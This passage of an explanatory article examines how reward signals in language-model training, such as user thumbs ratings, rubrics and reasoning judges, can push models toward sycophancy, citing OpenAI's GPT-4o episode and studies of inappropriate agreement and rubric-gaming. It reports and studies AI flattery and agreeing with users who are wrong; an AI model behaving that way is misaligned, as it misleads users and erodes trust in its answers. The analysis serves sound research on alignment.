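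An extra signal can do this even if the primary one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favours honesty until thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings make up 40% of the reward, and flattery above that level. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or say what made up its primary signal. It is unclear how new the use of these ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI statement, described such feedback as a normal part of shaping the company's models and blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term reactions.

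OpenAI's checks before release had three gaps:

- **Offline tests** of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that decided on a release measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, which gave the update to a small number of users, suggested that they liked it. These tests count thumbs, among other things, so a model trained to earn thumbs had an advantage.
- **Expert testers** weren't asked to look for sycophancy. Some reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive.

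The company later said that decision was wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an absolute score, so it can't show that a franker answer would have been better. The case is therefore not evidence against comparisons in particular. Nor does it show that they are reliable, because OpenAI's A/B tests, which normally include side-by-side preferences, did not reveal the problem. The users who gave the ratings had written the prompts themselves, so labeller and user were the same person, but what pleases someone now can still differ from what they would want on reflection.

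### Tracing the cause

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The episode is strong evidence that an assistant trained on human feedback can become sycophantic at that scale and still pass a large developer's tests. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Measuring the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback would require training the model again without it, and OpenAI has described no such test in its two statements.

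Sycophancy can also come from information about the user, without any change to the model's weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a short profile of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were artificial, so these figures don't show how often this happens with real users. But ChatGPT's memory feature supplies similar information, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

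Later system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, have the same limitation. Anthropic included sycophancy in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Reducing sycophancy may have caused some of that increase, but comparing two finished models can't establish this.

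### Who gives the scores now

Developers now draw rewards from several sources. In May 2025, OpenAI listed these considerations, among others: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules, and whether users like them. The table covers the main kinds of reward in recent reports and research.

| Source of reward | Who or what judges | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
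| Comparison-trained reward model | People or an AI model choose; the reward model then scores | Pairs for the labels, single responses in use |
| Thumbs | Users | One response |
| Rubric | Usually a language model | One response, criterion by criterion |
| Generative reward model | A language model that reasons in writing first | One response or a pair |
| Automatic check | A program | A final answer or a piece of code |

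Absolute scoring has therefore returned in several forms, mostly with machines assigning the scores. In the simplest form, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. This shows whether the answer is correct, but as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, developers must still decide whether to reward style, consistency or length as well, and by how much.

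### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement of a response into written criteria. A language model checks each one, and the reward adds up the results. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general formula

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. *RubricArmor* (2026) has a simpler version in which every criterion is pass or fail and the reward is the share passed. The table applies both to the blue sky answers, with the weighted total divided by 6 to keep it between 0 and 1.

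| Criterion | Weight | A | B ("Rayleigh scattering") | C ("It reflects the sea") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names scattering as the cause | 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Explains why blue and not red | 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Uses no unexplained technical term | 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Reward, equal weights** | | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Reward, weighted** | | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

If the criteria have equal weights, a correct answer ties with a wrong one, so someone has to choose the weights carefully. The last criterion also assumes the reader doesn't know the term, which is wrong for the physics student who had only forgotten it. A rubric still relies on a guess about the user, but a developer can read that guess and change it.

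*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software agents, compares rubric grading with ranking. Rubric grading takes less work than judging many pairs and gives each attempt an absolute score, but it is only as good as its list of criteria. Ranking needs no such list, but it doesn't produce scores that can be compared across tasks. Some developers combine the two. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model compares two responses during training and turns the differences into new criteria. Part of its task is to look for responses that satisfy the wording of the existing rubric but miss its purpose.

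Bad criteria can teach a model bad behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained copies of a small Llama model, some on rubrics for 20 values and others on rubrics for their opposites. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The difference was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training. The team had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions.

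### Judges that reason

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the clearest break with the standard pipeline. DeepSeek uses rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it has replaced the reward model that outputs a single number with rubrics and a generative reward model, which reasons before it scores. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to answer.

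DeepSeek reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but its description of the method doesn't include the number of annotations or a direct comparison with an ordinary reward model. Because the policy judges its own answers, it may miss the same errors it failed to recognise when writing them. These rewards affect the released model only indirectly, because DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models and then trained the final one to imitate them.

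Other judges are trained on scores from AI models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses several leading models to score each response on every criterion, then trains a smaller judge to match the median score. As with ensembles of reward models, taking the median doesn't correct a mistake that most of the models share.

Some models still learn from human comparisons. The judge in *EnGRICH* (2026) trains on 48,000 pairs labelled only with a preference, and on others for which people also wrote their reasons. A second model checks whether the judge's critique covers those reasons. For example, if people preferred a response because the other one contained an arithmetic error, a judge that picks the same response only for being more detailed earns no credit for the point about the error.

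### What the laboratories keep private

OpenAI credits part of the improved alignment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to changes in how it grades responses during reinforcement learning. But the training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't name the reward signals, so readers can't tell whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still count or how much of the grading people do. The card does describe how OpenAI collects conversations in which users reported a factual error and tests whether the new model repeats the error, which uses feedback without rewarding popularity.

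OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European Union law, adds that the company may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. Experienced professionals also created examples of office work for the model. OpenAI published how many labellers worked on InstructGPT, where most of them lived, how often they agreed and what it told them to prioritise. Neither the summary nor the card's section on training gives any of these details for GPT-6 Astra.
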